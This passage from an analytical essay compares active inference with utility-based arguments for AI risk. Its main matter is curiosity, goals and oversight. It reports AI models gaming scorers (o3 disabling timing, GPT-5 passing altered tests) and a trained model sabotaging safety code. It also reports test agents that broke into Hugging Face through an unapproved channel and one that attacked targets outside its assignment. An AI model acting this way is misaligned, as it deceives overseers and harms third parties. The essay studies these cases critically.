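(0.99 × 0.1) / (0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.9) = 0.92

so it decides that the room is probably warm and leaves the heater off. A stronger preference makes this worse. At 0.999, the agent would be 99% sure that the room was warm.

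A designer can prevent this by giving the agent two distributions. The agent uses one to interpret its observations and forecast each plan's outcome, and the other only to score those forecasts. It then gives the room a 10% chance of being warm, compares this with its preference for 99%, and turns on the heater.

Da Costa and colleagues separate the two less sharply, because both of their distributions come from the agent's model of the world and its preferences can change with what it observes. A heating agent that spent a winter in a cold house might come to prefer the cold, and would then satisfy its preferences by doing nothing. This is another form of the thirsty agent's easy way out. Fixing the preferences prevents this, but then the agent can't learn better ones.

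Keeping goals and beliefs separate also makes the design more conventional. An agent that predicts outcomes without letting its preferences bias the predictions, and then scores them against those preferences, is close to an ordinary planner with a utility function over states of the world. Much of its protection against wishful thinking comes from no longer treating goals as beliefs.

### Whether trained agents want reward

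Kiefer's first step also assumes that an agent trained on reward will want reward. Alex Turner, who proved the power-seeking theorems with colleagues, challenged this assumption in a 2022 LessWrong post, *Reward is not the optimization target*. In common training methods, reward strengthens whatever computations in the network led up to it. Suppose designers reward a robot for putting rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens the computations that recognize rubbish and steer towards the bin, so the robot may end up caring about something like rubbish in bins. If it later realizes that it could press the button that issues reward, it will judge this plan by what it already cares about, which doesn't include pressing the button. Similarly, many people know that a drug would give them great pleasure but decide never to try it.

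Turner argues that reward-seeking doesn't follow from the training method and needs a separate argument. He leaves open that some trained agents will seek reward. For example, an agent that accidentally presses the button early in training might well learn to want to press it again.

Language models now give some evidence. In June 2025 METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported that o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest models, sometimes hacked the scoring on its tests. It did so in about 0.7% of its attempts at a broad set of software tasks and about 30% of attempts at a set of AI research tasks, where it could usually see how the scoring worked. When asked to make a program faster, it found the correct answer that the grader had already calculated, returned that, and disabled part of the timing.

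In *ImpossibleBench* (2025), Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini measured cheating more directly by altering the tests in coding tasks to contradict the written instructions. A model could pass only by ignoring the instructions or exploiting the tests. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the time on one version of the benchmark.

These results show that training can produce models that pursue a high score, but they don't show that the models want reward. METR's scores weren't part of o3's training, so a high score couldn't bring it any reward. Turner could say that earlier training had rewarded similar tricks and the model had picked up the habit. The difference matters for prediction, because a model with a habit will repeat the kinds of tricks that worked in training, while a model that wants reward might try something completely new to get it.

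A study Anthropic published in November 2025 suggests that such habits can lead to other misbehaviour. The researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it on real coding environments where those methods worked. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded. In one test, it tried to sabotage code for AI safety research 12% of the time. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared. If the model had simply been pursuing reward, being told this should have made little difference to its other behaviour.

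Turner's argument applies less well to active inference agents than to ordinary trained networks. It relies on a difference between the signal that shapes an agent and the goals the agent ends up with. In a standard active inference agent, the two are not separate, because the agent scores every plan and uses the scores to choose one. If its preferences are about thermometer readings, it has a reason to use the lamp as soon as its model of the world includes the lamp.

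## Whether curiosity makes an agent safer to live with

Active inference researchers also make a more hopeful claim, that their agents would take an interest in people. In their white paper, Friston and colleagues call curiosity an "existential imperative". An agent that gathers evidence for its own model has to resolve its uncertainty about its surroundings, which usually include other agents. The researchers think a truly intelligent successor to today's image and text generators would become curious about its users. It would want to know which of its outputs they would choose, and would ask them questions as well as answer theirs.

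They contrast this with reinforcement learning, whose Bayesian version they treat as a special case of active inference. They describe a reinforcement learning agent as having a very precise preference about one outcome, reward, and hardly any about the rest. An active inference agent has many preferences, some precise (not being eaten) and some loose (coffee in the morning, though tea is also fine), and tries to satisfy them together while it learns about the world.

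Friston and colleagues also claim that such agents do better by sharing their beliefs. They imagine a person in a large dark room who feels a tail, then some legs, then a trunk, and works out that there is an elephant. Six people calling out what they feel would work this out much sooner, provided they have a common language and the same ideas of what a trunk and a leg are. Friston and colleagues argue that agents who interact come to share parts of their models, which makes each easier for the others to predict and leads to shared goals. They expect superintelligence to emerge from networks of people and machines that share beliefs in this way. They allow eight years for this stage in their timetable and describe everything beyond the theory as "aspirational".

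In their alignment paper, Da Costa and colleagues define alignment in the same terms. One agent is aligned with another if its behavior has high evidence under the other's model of the world, meaning that the other finds it unsurprising. For example, an assistant that completes tasks as its user intended fits the user's model of a helpful assistant. The researchers expect an active inference assistant to ask clarifying questions about an unfamiliar request to reduce its uncertainty before acting.

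The definition works only if a person's model describes what she wants. A commuter whose train is late nine days out of ten assigns a late train a surprise of 0.11 and a punctual one a surprise of 2.30. Read literally, the definition counts the late train as better aligned. Da Costa and colleagues could answer that they mean her model of how things should ideally go, in which the train is on time. But then the machine has to separate her preferences from her forecasts, and a theory that writes both as probabilities is little help. A machine that confused the two might make her life more predictable without improving it.

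Da Costa and colleagues sketch a version of Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, under which a robot may not let a human come to harm, by giving a machine a strong preference for people's well-being. They note that such a machine would do what it calculated was best for people, even if those people had explicitly ordered it not to. They suggest limiting the machine's power to intervene until it understands people well enough.

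### A robot with a question

Suppose a household robot thinks its owner is equally likely to want tea or coffee. It can ask the owner, who will tell it the truth, or her toddler, who will name one of the drinks at random. The robot has no preference about which word it hears.

| Plan | Divergence | Ambiguity | Expected free energy | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the owner | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
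| Ask the toddler | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |

Under both plans the robot expects to hear "tea" half the time, which matches its indifference, so the divergence is zero. The toddler's answer is random, like the broken thermometer's readings, so asking the toddler has an ambiguity of ln 2, or 0.693. The robot therefore asks the owner. The calculation doesn't depend on whether the robot will make a drink, so it would ask even if the kettle were broken.

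A utility maximizer would also ask if it could use the answer. Suppose the right drink is worth 1, the wrong one is worth 0, and interrupting the owner subtracts 0.1. A robot that guesses can expect 0.5, and a robot that asks first can expect 0.9. It doesn't need to value information for its own sake, because it can foresee that the answer will lead to a better drink. Decision theorists call this benefit the value of information, the most reward an agent would give up to resolve its uncertainty (here, 0.5). If the kettle is broken, the robot can't use the answer, so the value is zero and it doesn't ask.

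Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, worked out how the two kinds of curiosity are related. In a POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, the agent can't see the state of the world and has to act on clues. The agent that earns the most reward in such a problem, called Bayes-optimal, keeps track of how likely each state is and plans knowing that later clues will change these estimates. Wei works at VERSES and thanks Friston, Kiefer and Da Costa for their comments, so the paper comes from within the active inference community.

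Wei shows that the standard active inference agent plans as if it would learn nothing from its later observations. To such a robot, "ask, then make tea" seems no more likely to please the owner than "make tea", and asking carries a penalty. The information bonus compensates by adding 0.693 to the plan that starts with a question, so the robot asks, hears "coffee" and changes its plan. Wei concludes that this bonus lets expected free energy approximate the Bayes-optimal agent. Much of the curiosity that proponents admire therefore substitutes for foresight that a good maximizer already has.

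The substitute is imperfect because the bonus is the same size whether or not the information is useful. The standard agent's net gain from asking is 0.693 − 0.1β, where β is the sharpness of the robot's preferences, whether or not the kettle works. Sophisticated inference, the newer scheme that takes future learning into account, also keeps the bonus.

| Agent | Asks when it will make a drink | Asks when the kettle is broken |
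|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal maximizer | Yes | No |
| Standard active inference, β = 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Standard active inference, β = 10 | No | No |
| Sophisticated inference, β = 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Sophisticated inference, β = 10 | Yes | No |

Wei warns that an active inference agent may be "distracted" by information and neglect its task. The remedy is to sharpen the agent's preferences until reward outweighs curiosity, but in the standard scheme this can also keep it from asking useful questions.

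Wei also proves a limit on how much reward each kind of agent can lose compared with the Bayes-optimal one, and the limit is lower with the bonus than without it. But a lower limit on the worst case doesn't mean the curious agent always does better. The proof also assumes that every observation is expected to yield at least 2 nats of information, which is more than the answer to a question with seven possible answers can provide.

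Only the active inference agent gives something up to get information it will never use. This is a real difference between the two agents, but a narrower one than the white paper suggests.

### The frozen lake

Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019) compared the two approaches experimentally in *Active inference*. The agent starts in a corner of a frozen lake, a three-by-three grid. One of two squares holds a frisbee, and the other has a hole in the ice. The agent has up to 15 moves to reach the frisbee, which scores 100. Falling into the hole ends the episode with nothing. They tested each agent under two conditions, with 200 runs of 500 episodes in each. In one, the frisbee stayed in a fixed place. In the other, the frisbee and the hole swapped places five times during each run.

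| Agent | Average score, fixed places | Average score, places swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, 10% random moves | 97.8 | 66.1 |
| Q-learning, random moves fading out | 80.4 | 65.1 |
| Bayesian reinforcement learning | 99.8 | 64.4 |
| Active inference | 99.9 | 98.9 |
| Active inference with no preferences | 50.0 | 50.2 |

Q-learning is a simple way to learn by trial and error how much reward to expect from each move. The Bayesian agent also keeps probabilities for where its moves lead and where the reward is.

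Curiosity probably had little to do with the active inference agent's striking lead in the last column. Sajid and colleagues had given the agent a model that included both possible arrangements of the lake, so after one bad episode it inferred that the frisbee and the hole had changed places. The Bayesian agent had no such model and had to gather enough new evidence to outweigh everything it had collected for the old arrangement, which took longer with each swap. Sajid and colleagues acknowledge that a reinforcement learning agent with a richer model might do as well.

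The runs without reward test curiosity more directly. In a separate test with 100 agents and 100 episodes each, Q-learning agents that had never received a reward went round in circles and scored 0. Active inference agents without preferences scored 44.0, because they explored and sometimes found the frisbee. But the Bayesian agents, which explore by acting on guesses drawn from their own beliefs, scored 39.9. Penalizing the hole, without rewarding anything, was enough to make all three kinds of agent avoid both the hole and the frisbee until time ran out.

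The agent with no preferences fell into the hole about half the time. Sajid and colleagues call this "very sensible" for an agent that only wants information, because finding either the hole or the frisbee reveals where the other is. An agent driven only by curiosity has no reason to avoid a disaster that is as informative as a success.

In a last set of runs, Sajid and colleagues let the agents learn their own preferences from what happened to them. Some fell into the hole early on, came to expect this of themselves, and began to seek out holes. One version was also learning about the lake, so it explored at first, but after five trials it went straight to the hole. By the standards of active inference, this agent is a success because it has settled into a consistent way of behaving. Sajid and colleagues grant that a designer with a task in mind wouldn't want an agent to develop "ulterior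 motives".

The hole-seekers show that an agent can follow the theory faithfully and still learn from experience to prefer something its designers would hate. This counterexample refutes any general claim that following the theory prevents such preferences. The experiment can't show whether a curious machine would be considerate, because its toy world, a frozen lake of nine squares, has no one else in it. It also doesn't show how preferences would form in an agent that can plan for years and talk to people.

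### Gatekeepers on the motorway

Walters, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Free Energy Risk Metrics for Systemically Safe AI*, built a simulation more relevant to safety, with 24 self-driving cars on a motorway. Twelve are background traffic, and the other twelve start in a "Hotshot" style, with tailgating and aggressive lane changes. Some of the Hotshot cars have a gatekeeper, a program that supervises the driving and can switch the car to a "Defensive" style.

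Every five steps, each gatekeeper simulates 128 possible futures, ten steps ahead, and calculates the expected loss from crashes, from missing the target speed and from driving too close to others. It averages its result with those of nearby cars, switches to the defensive style if the average is too high, and switches back once the average has fallen far enough. Walters and colleagues simulated 1,200 worlds for each arrangement, with gatekeepers in four of the twelve cars or in all of them, and compared the results with those of fleets that always drove in one style.

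With gatekeepers in all twelve cars, crashes stayed about as rare as in the defensive fleet for the first half of the run, while the cars went almost as fast as the hotshots. Crashes then rose above the defensive fleet's level. With four gatekeepers, there were only slightly fewer crashes than in the hotshot fleet.

This is decent evidence that looking ahead prevents accidents, but it isn't evidence about curiosity, because the gatekeepers could see everything relevant on the road and Walters and colleagues therefore dropped the information term. They note that what remained was "identical to time-discounted expected utility", so a utility maximizer in the gatekeepers' role would have made the same decisions. The gatekeepers did pool their results, as the white paper would recommend, but they did so because the designers had written that rule. Without a run in which each gatekeeper decided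 alone, we can't tell how much the pooling helped.

For safety-critical uses, Walters and colleagues suggest a different score that penalizes information gain, the same one Millidge and his coauthors got by extending free energy directly into the future. Walters and colleagues would keep the curious version for fields such as research or the arts, where surprises do less harm. That seems sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that curiosity makes these agents safe.

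### Experiments on people

A robot can learn about people by experimenting on them as well as by asking. Suppose it wants to know which of two noises frightens a child. If it asks, the child's answer will be right 80% of the time, for an expected information gain of 0.193 nats. If it plays one of the noises, the child's reaction will show for certain which one is frightening, for a gain of 0.693 nats. A robot with no preference about the child's state will play the noise because it learns more that way.

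Now suppose the robot's preferences assign a probability of 0.99 to the child being calm. Making the noise has a 50% chance of frightening the child, which lowers that plan's expected log preference by 2.30. The plan offers only 0.50 more information than asking the question, so the robot asks. It would make the noise if the preferred probability of a calm child were below about 0.73. As with the warehouses, the protection depends on a designer having thought to include the preference.

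A reward maximizer might also experiment on people, but only if it could use the results. In this respect a curious agent is more dangerous, because it might experiment on them even if the results had no other use.

Curiosity also weakens the argument that active inference agents know when to stop. The divergence term has a point beyond which more is worse, but the information term rewards further investigation as long as something uncertain is left to observe, which is always the case in a changing world. An agent that values information for its own sake has a reason beyond those Bostrom gave to want telescopes, laboratories and computers, even if its other preferences are modest. Sharp preferences about other things would limit this, but they would also make the agent less curious in practice, and so less like the one Friston and colleagues describe.

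A defender could say that a curious machine would want to keep people around because they are among the most complicated things in the world. That may be right, but the machine might still harm them, as biologists often harm the mice they keep for study. It would also have less reason to be curious about people once it had learned to predict them very well.

### Two agents and one charger

Sharing beliefs can end conflicts caused by misunderstanding, but some conflicts have other causes. On LessWrong, Leventov faced the objection that two identical agents would still be in conflict if there were only enough resources for one of them.

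Two identical robots share a charger that can keep only one of them running. They have shared all their beliefs and agree on every fact, including the charger's limit. Each gives a preferred probability of 0.99 to being charged itself. The robot that gets the charger has a divergence of 0.01 from its preferences, and the other has a divergence of 4.61. Their models are the same, but "I am charged" refers to a different robot in each.

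If the two robots toss a coin for the charger, each has a divergence of 1.61 before the toss, for a total of 3.23. If they settle in advance who gets it, the total is 4.62. Two maximizers with the utility ln P would have the same total expected utility either way. So active inference's preference for uncertain outcomes, which looked like a defect in a paperclip machine, gives these robots a joint reason to be fair. But each would still rather have the charger for certain, and the robot that loses the toss has good reason to break the deal.

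The robots would stop competing if both wanted one of them to be charged and neither minded which. Da Costa and colleagues discuss populations that reach this kind of arrangement, where all the agents share one model, including its preferences, and every agent has the group's goal. They cite simulations in which populations moved towards it, though possibly on an evolutionary timescale. They also point out that alignment doesn't require understanding. Gut bacteria, for example, are mostly aligned with the person they live in, but presumably have no theory of what that person wants.

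Friston and colleagues also see risks in shared intelligence. They mention that agents that prefer to interact with certain others can form echo chambers, and they warn that a network of intelligent agents could develop relations like those between predators and prey.

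## Whether today's AI systems have goals, and which dangers are expected instead

So far both sides have assumed that the machine has a goal, such as a high score, a warm room or many paperclips. But some people in and around active inference think today's AI systems have no goals of their own to pursue against our interests, and they worry about different dangers.

### Goals as a useful fiction

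Tim Scarfe, who hosts the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk, made this case in a Substack essay, *Agentialism and the Free Energy Principle*. In a LinkedIn post introducing the essay, he asked why so many AI researchers think in terms of goals if goals are only an "anthropomorphic instrumental fiction". An instrumental fiction is a story we tell because it helps us predict things, such as that water wants to run downhill. He also thinks planning emerges from the whole system of agents, their surroundings and the information they share, rather than happening inside individual agents. One of his examples is that evolution has produced a crab-like body several times in unrelated animals, which looks like planning although nobody planned it.

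Scarfe concludes that the case for existential risk rests on a mistake. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis treats intelligence and goals as separable, and instrumental convergence concerns what an agent would do to achieve its goals. Scarfe thinks intelligence and goals both emerge from physical processes and are probably entangled "in an extremely complex fashion". If so, nobody can simply give a very intelligent system any goal they choose.

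Scarfe applies the first part of this argument to people too, which weakens it. A burglar's goals would then be as fictional as a machine's, but we would still lock the door, because assuming he has goals helps us predict what he will do. The point about entanglement is more substantial, but it might mean that designers can't give a capable machine the goal they want, which would itself be a reason for concern.

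Scarfe also says that active inference agents shouldn't need explicit planning in theory, but that in practice engineers build them much like reinforcement learning systems, with explicit plans and goals. The preferred distribution in such a machine is a list of numbers that somebody typed in, so it seems odd to call it a fiction.

Jeff Beck takes a milder position in *Dr. Jeff Beck* (Machine Learning Street Talk, January 2026), an interview with Scarfe. Beck says that if an agent is anything that turns inputs into outputs, then a rock is an agent. He thinks agency is a matter of degree, because the free energy principle makes no structural distinction between agents and objects. People usually use "agency" to mean planning and counterfactual reasoning, which involve working out the consequences of several possible actions before choosing one.

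It is very hard to tell from the outside whether a system does this. A program that simulates thousands of futures would behave identically to one that looks up the same answers in an enormous table. Beck's solution is to look for the simplest description of the behaviour.

Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner works in a room of 20 by 20 squares and returns to its charging dock every evening. The robot and the dock can each be in 400 positions, so a table of the robot's moves would need 160,000 entries to cover every combination. The sentence "It takes the shortest clear path to the dock" covers all of them. If someone moves a chair, the table is out of date, but we can still use the sentence to predict where the robot will go. By Beck's standard, we may as well say that the robot is trying to reach the dock.

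Beck's one firm requirement is that an agent has to be physical. He wouldn't call a perfect simulation of his brain on a computer an agent, but he would if the same simulation were put in his body. He adds that a computer model could predict an agent's behavior with complete accuracy and still not be an agent. That is a reasonable way to use the word. But a program that can send emails, spend money and run code on other people's computers falls somewhere between his two cases, and the damage it could do depends on those connections, whether or not we call it an agent.

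### Software that isn't alive

Kiefer's more elaborate reason for denying that present systems have goals depends on "mortal computation", a term popularized by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. Ordinary software is in a sense immortal, because its owner can copy it to a new computer when the old one wears out. In mortal computation, what the system has learned depends on the peculiarities of one piece of hardware and is lost when that hardware fails.

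Kiefer's requirement that hardware fluctuations be part of the agent's thinking is a strong version of this. Ordinary computers suppress such fluctuations by treating one range of voltages as a 1 and another as a 0. Kiefer compares such a machine to a sign made of flaming letters. The fire makes the sign visible but has nothing to do with the message, and anything else that glowed would work as well.

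Kiefer thinks this matters more for desires than for beliefs. Almost any physical trace can store information if something can read it, so knowledge is easy to put into a machine, but a desire has to start movement from within. To explain the difference, he points out that someone who clears a pipe with a chemical cleaner doesn't become a corrosive agent, because the cleaner does the corroding. He suggests that today's AI may contain no agent at all at the level where we think we see an intelligent one. If so, such systems are less likely to become Machiavellian schemers by themselves.

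If he is right, it is also reassuring that the machines that are easiest to scale up would have the least agency. Digital systems can become very powerful partly because, unlike mortal systems, they can copy what they learn easily and without loss.

But it isn't clear that mortality affects behaviour. A language model usually chooses its next word using numbers from a program that imitates randomness. An engineer could take these numbers from electrical noise in a circuit instead, and the model's answers would look the same. Kiefer, following a suggestion by Sander Van de Cruys, describes this change as a first step towards mortal computation, but would say that the noise has to pervade the whole system, as it does in a brain. Even then, if a digital simulation could reproduce what the mortal system does, it could reproduce the harm too.

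Kiefer's argument may still matter for a different question, which is what we should hope for if machines ever replace us. He says that unless advanced AI can really feel and value things, its ascendancy would be "an unmitigated disaster for life", and that even committed transhumanists should agree. This could be true even if the machines behave well.

He doesn't think software without real motives is safe, either. In his view, the most serious immediate existential risk comes from trusting systems that only seem to be coherent agents. When a colleague has never deleted a file we needed, we assume she cares about our work and expect her to be careful in new situations. An AI system may have the same good record without caring about our work.

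For example, suppose an assistant gets through 1,000 tests without deleting anything important. If its true failure rate were 0.3%, it would still have about a 5% chance of passing them all, so the tests can't rule out a rate slightly below that. The result also applies only to situations like those tested. With the colleague, we fill the gap in evidence by assuming something about what she wants. Kiefer thinks we aren't justified in doing so with a system that wants nothing.

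Alignment theorists often worry that a system which behaves well in tests might have learned the wrong goal, while Kiefer suspects that it has no goal. On either view, good behavior in familiar situations is weak evidence of how the system will behave in unfamiliar ones.

### A loop that is closing

In an interview published by VERSES, Friston says that language models can predict what comes next, but that this "is not under their control". To be an agent, he says, a model would have to choose whom to listen to and, strictly speaking, issue the prompts itself. The show notes of Machine Learning Street Talk's *DOES AI HAVE AGENCY?* (2024), an episode with Friston and his colleague Riddhi Pitliya, similarly associate agency with organisms that appear to plan many steps ahead.

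This was a fair description of a chatbot that waits for a question. It fits current AI agents less well, because in them a language model decides what to look up, writes instructions for other copies of itself and reads the results. A person still sets the original task, but people who work on tasks set by others are generally considered agents too.

Jan Kulveit and his coauthors, who include Leventov, anticipated this in *Predictive Minds* (2023), which describes language models as atypical active inference agents. Kulveit explains the idea in his interview with Filan. When he moves his hand, what he sees changes at once. A language model in training receives text, which serves as its sensations, but nothing it does affects that text. After its release, its outputs do affect the world, because people post them online or act on them, but the model lacks a fast connection from its actions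 back to what it perceives and learns.

A small example shows how a slow connection might work. Suppose a model assigns a 70% probability to one of two phrases, but people use each half the time. The divergence between the real frequencies and the model's prediction is 0.087. If half of all new text then comes from the model, the first phrase appears 60% of the time in that text. The divergence falls to 0.023, although the model has learned nothing, because its output has moved the real frequencies towards its prediction.

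This is not yet a goal, because the model didn't produce the text in order to be right later. It would be more like a goal if training strengthened outputs that led to predictable inputs. *Predictive Minds* gives reasons to think the loop between a model's outputs and its later inputs may soon close. According to the paper, this could make models more self-aware and give them a drive to reduce prediction error by changing the world.

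Kulveit's account of preferences adds a reason for concern. He says an active inference system without built-in preferences would explore a little and otherwise try to make its environment more predictable. In animals, evolution prevented this by fixing some expectations, such as a normal body temperature, that learning can't revise. The brain then learns other goals that support these. For example, someone who expects to be warm outdoors learns to expect to be wearing a sweater. Language models didn't inherit any such fixed expectations. Training them to be helpful may partly serve the same purpose, but nobody has shown that it would still do so once the loop is fast.

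This warning is based on the same theory as Friston's reassurance. Friston holds that a language model isn't an agent because it doesn't control its inputs, while Kulveit thinks engineers are likely to add that control.

### Behaviour that goals predict

Alignment theorists can accept much of what Scarfe, Beck and Kiefer say about real goals, because the alignment argument is about behaviour. A system that keeps finding ways around obstacles to some outcome is a danger to people who are in its way, whether or not it wants anything in a deeper sense.

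The LessWrong post *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* concerns wanting in this behavioural sense. One commenter quotes Nate Soares, who argues that the world is too large and chaotic for anyone to write out a complete plan in advance. In his example, a biologist runs 20 experiments that can each turn out in ten ways, so a complete plan would have to cover 10²⁰ sequences of results. She manages by looking at each result and then working out what to do next. So a system that can carry out long projects has to keep correcting its course towards the outcome, which from the outside looks like wanting it.

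The commenter isn't sure this follows. We might build a system that is very good at answering "Which action would maximize the expected amount of Y?" without wanting Y. It would use its skill at predicting what leads to what, and would answer the same question about Z just as readily.

That seems right about the part that answers questions. But someone can write a short program that repeatedly queries that part for the action that would produce the most Y, carries out the action and reports the result. The combined system pursues Y despite obstacles, even if no part of it does so alone. Many AI agents have roughly this structure. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats it as an open question whether advanced AI will be agentic by default or remain more like a tool. The question is hard partly because people can so easily turn a tool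 into an agent.

Kiefer's warning limits this reply, which works only if attributing goals to a system predicts what the system will do. A description that fits familiar cases may fail in new ones, so it helps to look at how consistently actual systems behave.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 short descriptions. A utility function could account for the choices, and it fit better for more capable models. Preference cycles like that of Omohundro's traveller made up less than 1% of cases in the largest models. Some of the preferences were disturbing, since models seemed to value people's lives differently depending on where they lived.

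Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) criticized this kind of test in *Randomness, Not Representation*. They found that small changes in how researchers present a question can substantially change a model's apparent values. A test that forces a choice between two lives cannot record that a model values them equally. When they allowed a neutral answer, much of the apparent ranking of nationalities disappeared.

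The criticism is strongest against the claims about particular values. It explains less well why choices become more orderly as models improve, since forced choices between things a model doesn't care about should produce more cyclic preferences. But a model could give orderly answers to a questionnaire without having a goal. It could learn from human writing which outcomes people usually prefer, and repeat those preferences consistently, without doing anything to bring the outcomes about.

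Reports from 2026 give more evidence about how AI systems act. In August, METR published an investigation of a July incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hundreds of agents took part, and they exchanged messages and files through an unapproved channel, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scorer worked, which makes this a case of large-scale reward hacking. In September, The Next Web reported that the UK AI Security Institute had seen a related problem in simulation. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with its safeguards against hacking switched off, sometimes attacked targets outside its assignment without being asked.

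The philosopher Maarten Boudry thinks people read too much into the Hugging Face attack. He compares the agents to a chess engine, which single-mindedly pursues checkmate but has no other goals. Evolved creatures, by contrast, have goals that apply in every context, including staying alive and resisting interference. He sees no evidence that the agents cared about their own existence apart from the task, or that they resisted shutdown after people discovered them. The attack ended when Hugging Face's security team stepped in.

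Boudry may well be right that the agents had no wish to survive. But this is evidence against an animal-like survival instinct, whereas Omohundro's chess robot would preserve itself only for the sake of its task. We also learn little from the fact that these agents stopped unless they saw the shutdown coming and could have prevented it.

The comparison with a chess engine also weakens his argument. An engine stays on the board because its program allows only legal moves. The agents in the July incident had a task with boundaries, and they crossed those boundaries because something outside was useful for the task. This doesn't settle whether they had goals in Kiefer's sense, but someone who assumed that they were pursuing a high score would have predicted their behaviour better than someone who assumed that they wanted nothing.

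### Agency without much intelligence

Ali Hossaini, an engineer at King's College London and a critic of the standard argument for AI risk, agrees that today's systems pursue only goals that people assign to them. He thinks the nearer threat is that digital systems will acquire the kind of agency living things have, using energy from their surroundings to maintain and reproduce themselves. This wouldn't require high intelligence, since bacteria, slime moulds and insects had robust agency long before anything on Earth could reason.

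Hossaini and Kiefer both draw on biology and thermodynamics, but they disagree about whether software could have this kind of agency. Kiefer thinks it needs special hardware, and he urges great caution in building complex synthetic life. Hossaini thinks it could emerge in digital systems, and cites work on embodied neural networks and computing inspired by biology.

Computer worms give his worry some support. In 1988 a fairly short program spread itself across the early internet and disabled thousands of machines. It had no motives, and nobody would call it intelligent. It did harm because it copied itself faster than people could remove it, and administrators had to disconnect their computers. Kiefer could say, perhaps rightly, that the worm was no more alive than a flaming sign, but it did this harm anyway.

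### People who only approve

According to the overview of his interview with Machine Learning Street Talk, Beck is less afraid of a rogue superintelligence than of humans becoming "reward function selectors", couch potatoes who only accept or reject what machines produce.

This could happen even if every machine did what its users wanted. People who stop writing, calculating or diagnosing for themselves gradually lose the ability to judge whether someone else has done it well. Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions a day, 10 of them harmful. A careful reviewer who catches 80% of the harmful ones lets two through. If years of easy approval have made her less attentive and she now catches only 20%, she lets eight through, even though the system makes no more harmful decisions than before.

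So Beck's danger adds to the one alignment theorists describe rather than replacing it. Their proposals for controlling a capable machine nearly always include a person who notices when something is wrong and stops the machine. If that person only clicks "approve", a machine that pursues the wrong goal is much less likely to be stopped.

Beck also proposes a remedy for the classic failure. He would infer goals from people's behaviour (inverse reinforcement learning) and then change those goals in small steps. This is essentially the recipe from the comments under Byrnes's post, which makes it more likely that the commenter was Beck. But the problem he is worried about could limit the remedy. If people mostly approve and reject, a machine that learns from their behaviour will find out what they accept, but not how they would have done the work or what else they would have tried.

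### Too many connections

Friston himself fears that we are connecting everything too closely. In the theory, a thing is separate from its surroundings because it has a Markov blanket, a set of states between its inside and its outside. Once we know the state of the blanket, we can learn nothing more about the outside from the inside. The usual example is the membrane of a cell. In his interview with Singularity, Friston says that such boundaries depend on sparse coupling, in which each thing directly affects only a few others. He compares this to a sculpture, whose beauty comes from the stone that the sculptor removed.

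Friston thinks that giving people too much ability to communicate, and many aspects of globalization, could damage the structure that lets us be individuals. If each of 1,000 people is in direct contact with only ten others, most of what happens in the group reaches any one person through the people she knows, who form her blanket. If everyone is in contact with everyone, her blanket consists of all the others, and no one in the group is left outside it. In biology, Friston says, a thing that loses its boundary decays and dies. He hopes we are going through a sort of adolescence and will get used to being able to reach anybody.

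Friston's step from cells to societies needs more argument than he gives. A person who exchanges messages with the whole world still has a skin, though she loses some independence of mind. That loss may be serious, but it doesn't kill her. Friston also doesn't say how much connection is too much. His warning against too much connection is hard to reconcile with the white paper's hope of reaching superintelligence through shared beliefs.

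Still, the idea applies quite well to machines supposed to check one another. If ten monitoring systems each miss a dangerous action one time in ten, and their mistakes are independent, all ten miss it one time in ten billion. If they share their conclusions and always agree, they all miss it one time in ten. The July incident involved a failure of this kind. OpenAI had meant to isolate its agents, but they found a way to communicate.

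Friston also thinks that intelligence "can't get too large", a limit that Machine Learning Street Talk's *Karl Friston* (2025) calls a "Goldilocks principle". His remarks about sparse coupling suggest one possible reason for this limit, which is that a growing system has to stay connected enough to act as one thing without losing the internal boundaries that make it work.

A limit like this would count against the picture of a single machine whose intelligence grows without end. It would do little to weaken the argument about danger unless it were fairly low, because a machine with limited intelligence could still be much more capable than the people trying to control it. Many systems below the limit could also work together, as the agents in July did, and the size of each one wouldn't restrict what they did as a group.

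### Who would buy a harmful machine

Another reason Friston doesn't worry much about harmful AI is that he thinks customers wouldn't want it. In the Singularity interview, he says we won't buy artificial intelligences that are "like too many paperclips to our detriment". He considers the market part of natural selection, which he sees as a way of testing hypotheses. On this account, each kind of organism is a hypothesis about what will do well in its environment, and those that fit badly disappear, as harmful products would.

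This argument is convincing for some products. The office in his example, which locks its occupants inside, would probably not sell twice, because the buyer suffers the harm, notices it at once, and survives to complain. The argument is much weaker if any of these conditions is missing.

The harm often falls on people other than the buyer. Suppose a company can earn an extra $1 million a year from an AI system that costs 50,000 other people $100 each. The total harm is $5 million, but the company still profits, so it will buy the system unless a law or a lawsuit prevents it. The harm may also be hard to see. Drivers bought leaded petrol for most of the twentieth century because it made their engines run better, and they couldn't see the damage to children's brains when they bought it. A capable machine that behaved well in every demonstration would be even harder for a customer to judge.

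Selection also depends on people surviving failures and learning from them. Markets improved aircraft and medicines partly through accidents that killed people. Alignment theorists worry most about an accident that nobody could recover from, and a process that improves only after failures can't protect us against the first failure of that kind.

A machine can also do damage without being sold. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in a test, and Hugging Face was not their customer.

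Friston himself says that selection stops working well when the environment changes too quickly for anything to adapt to it, and he calls this "a real concern" now that people create more of their environment than nature does. AI is among the fastest-changing parts of that environment, so his confidence in buyers depends on AI developing slowly enough for them to find out what they have bought before the next version replaces it.

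## Whether arguments for AI risk need a utility maximizer

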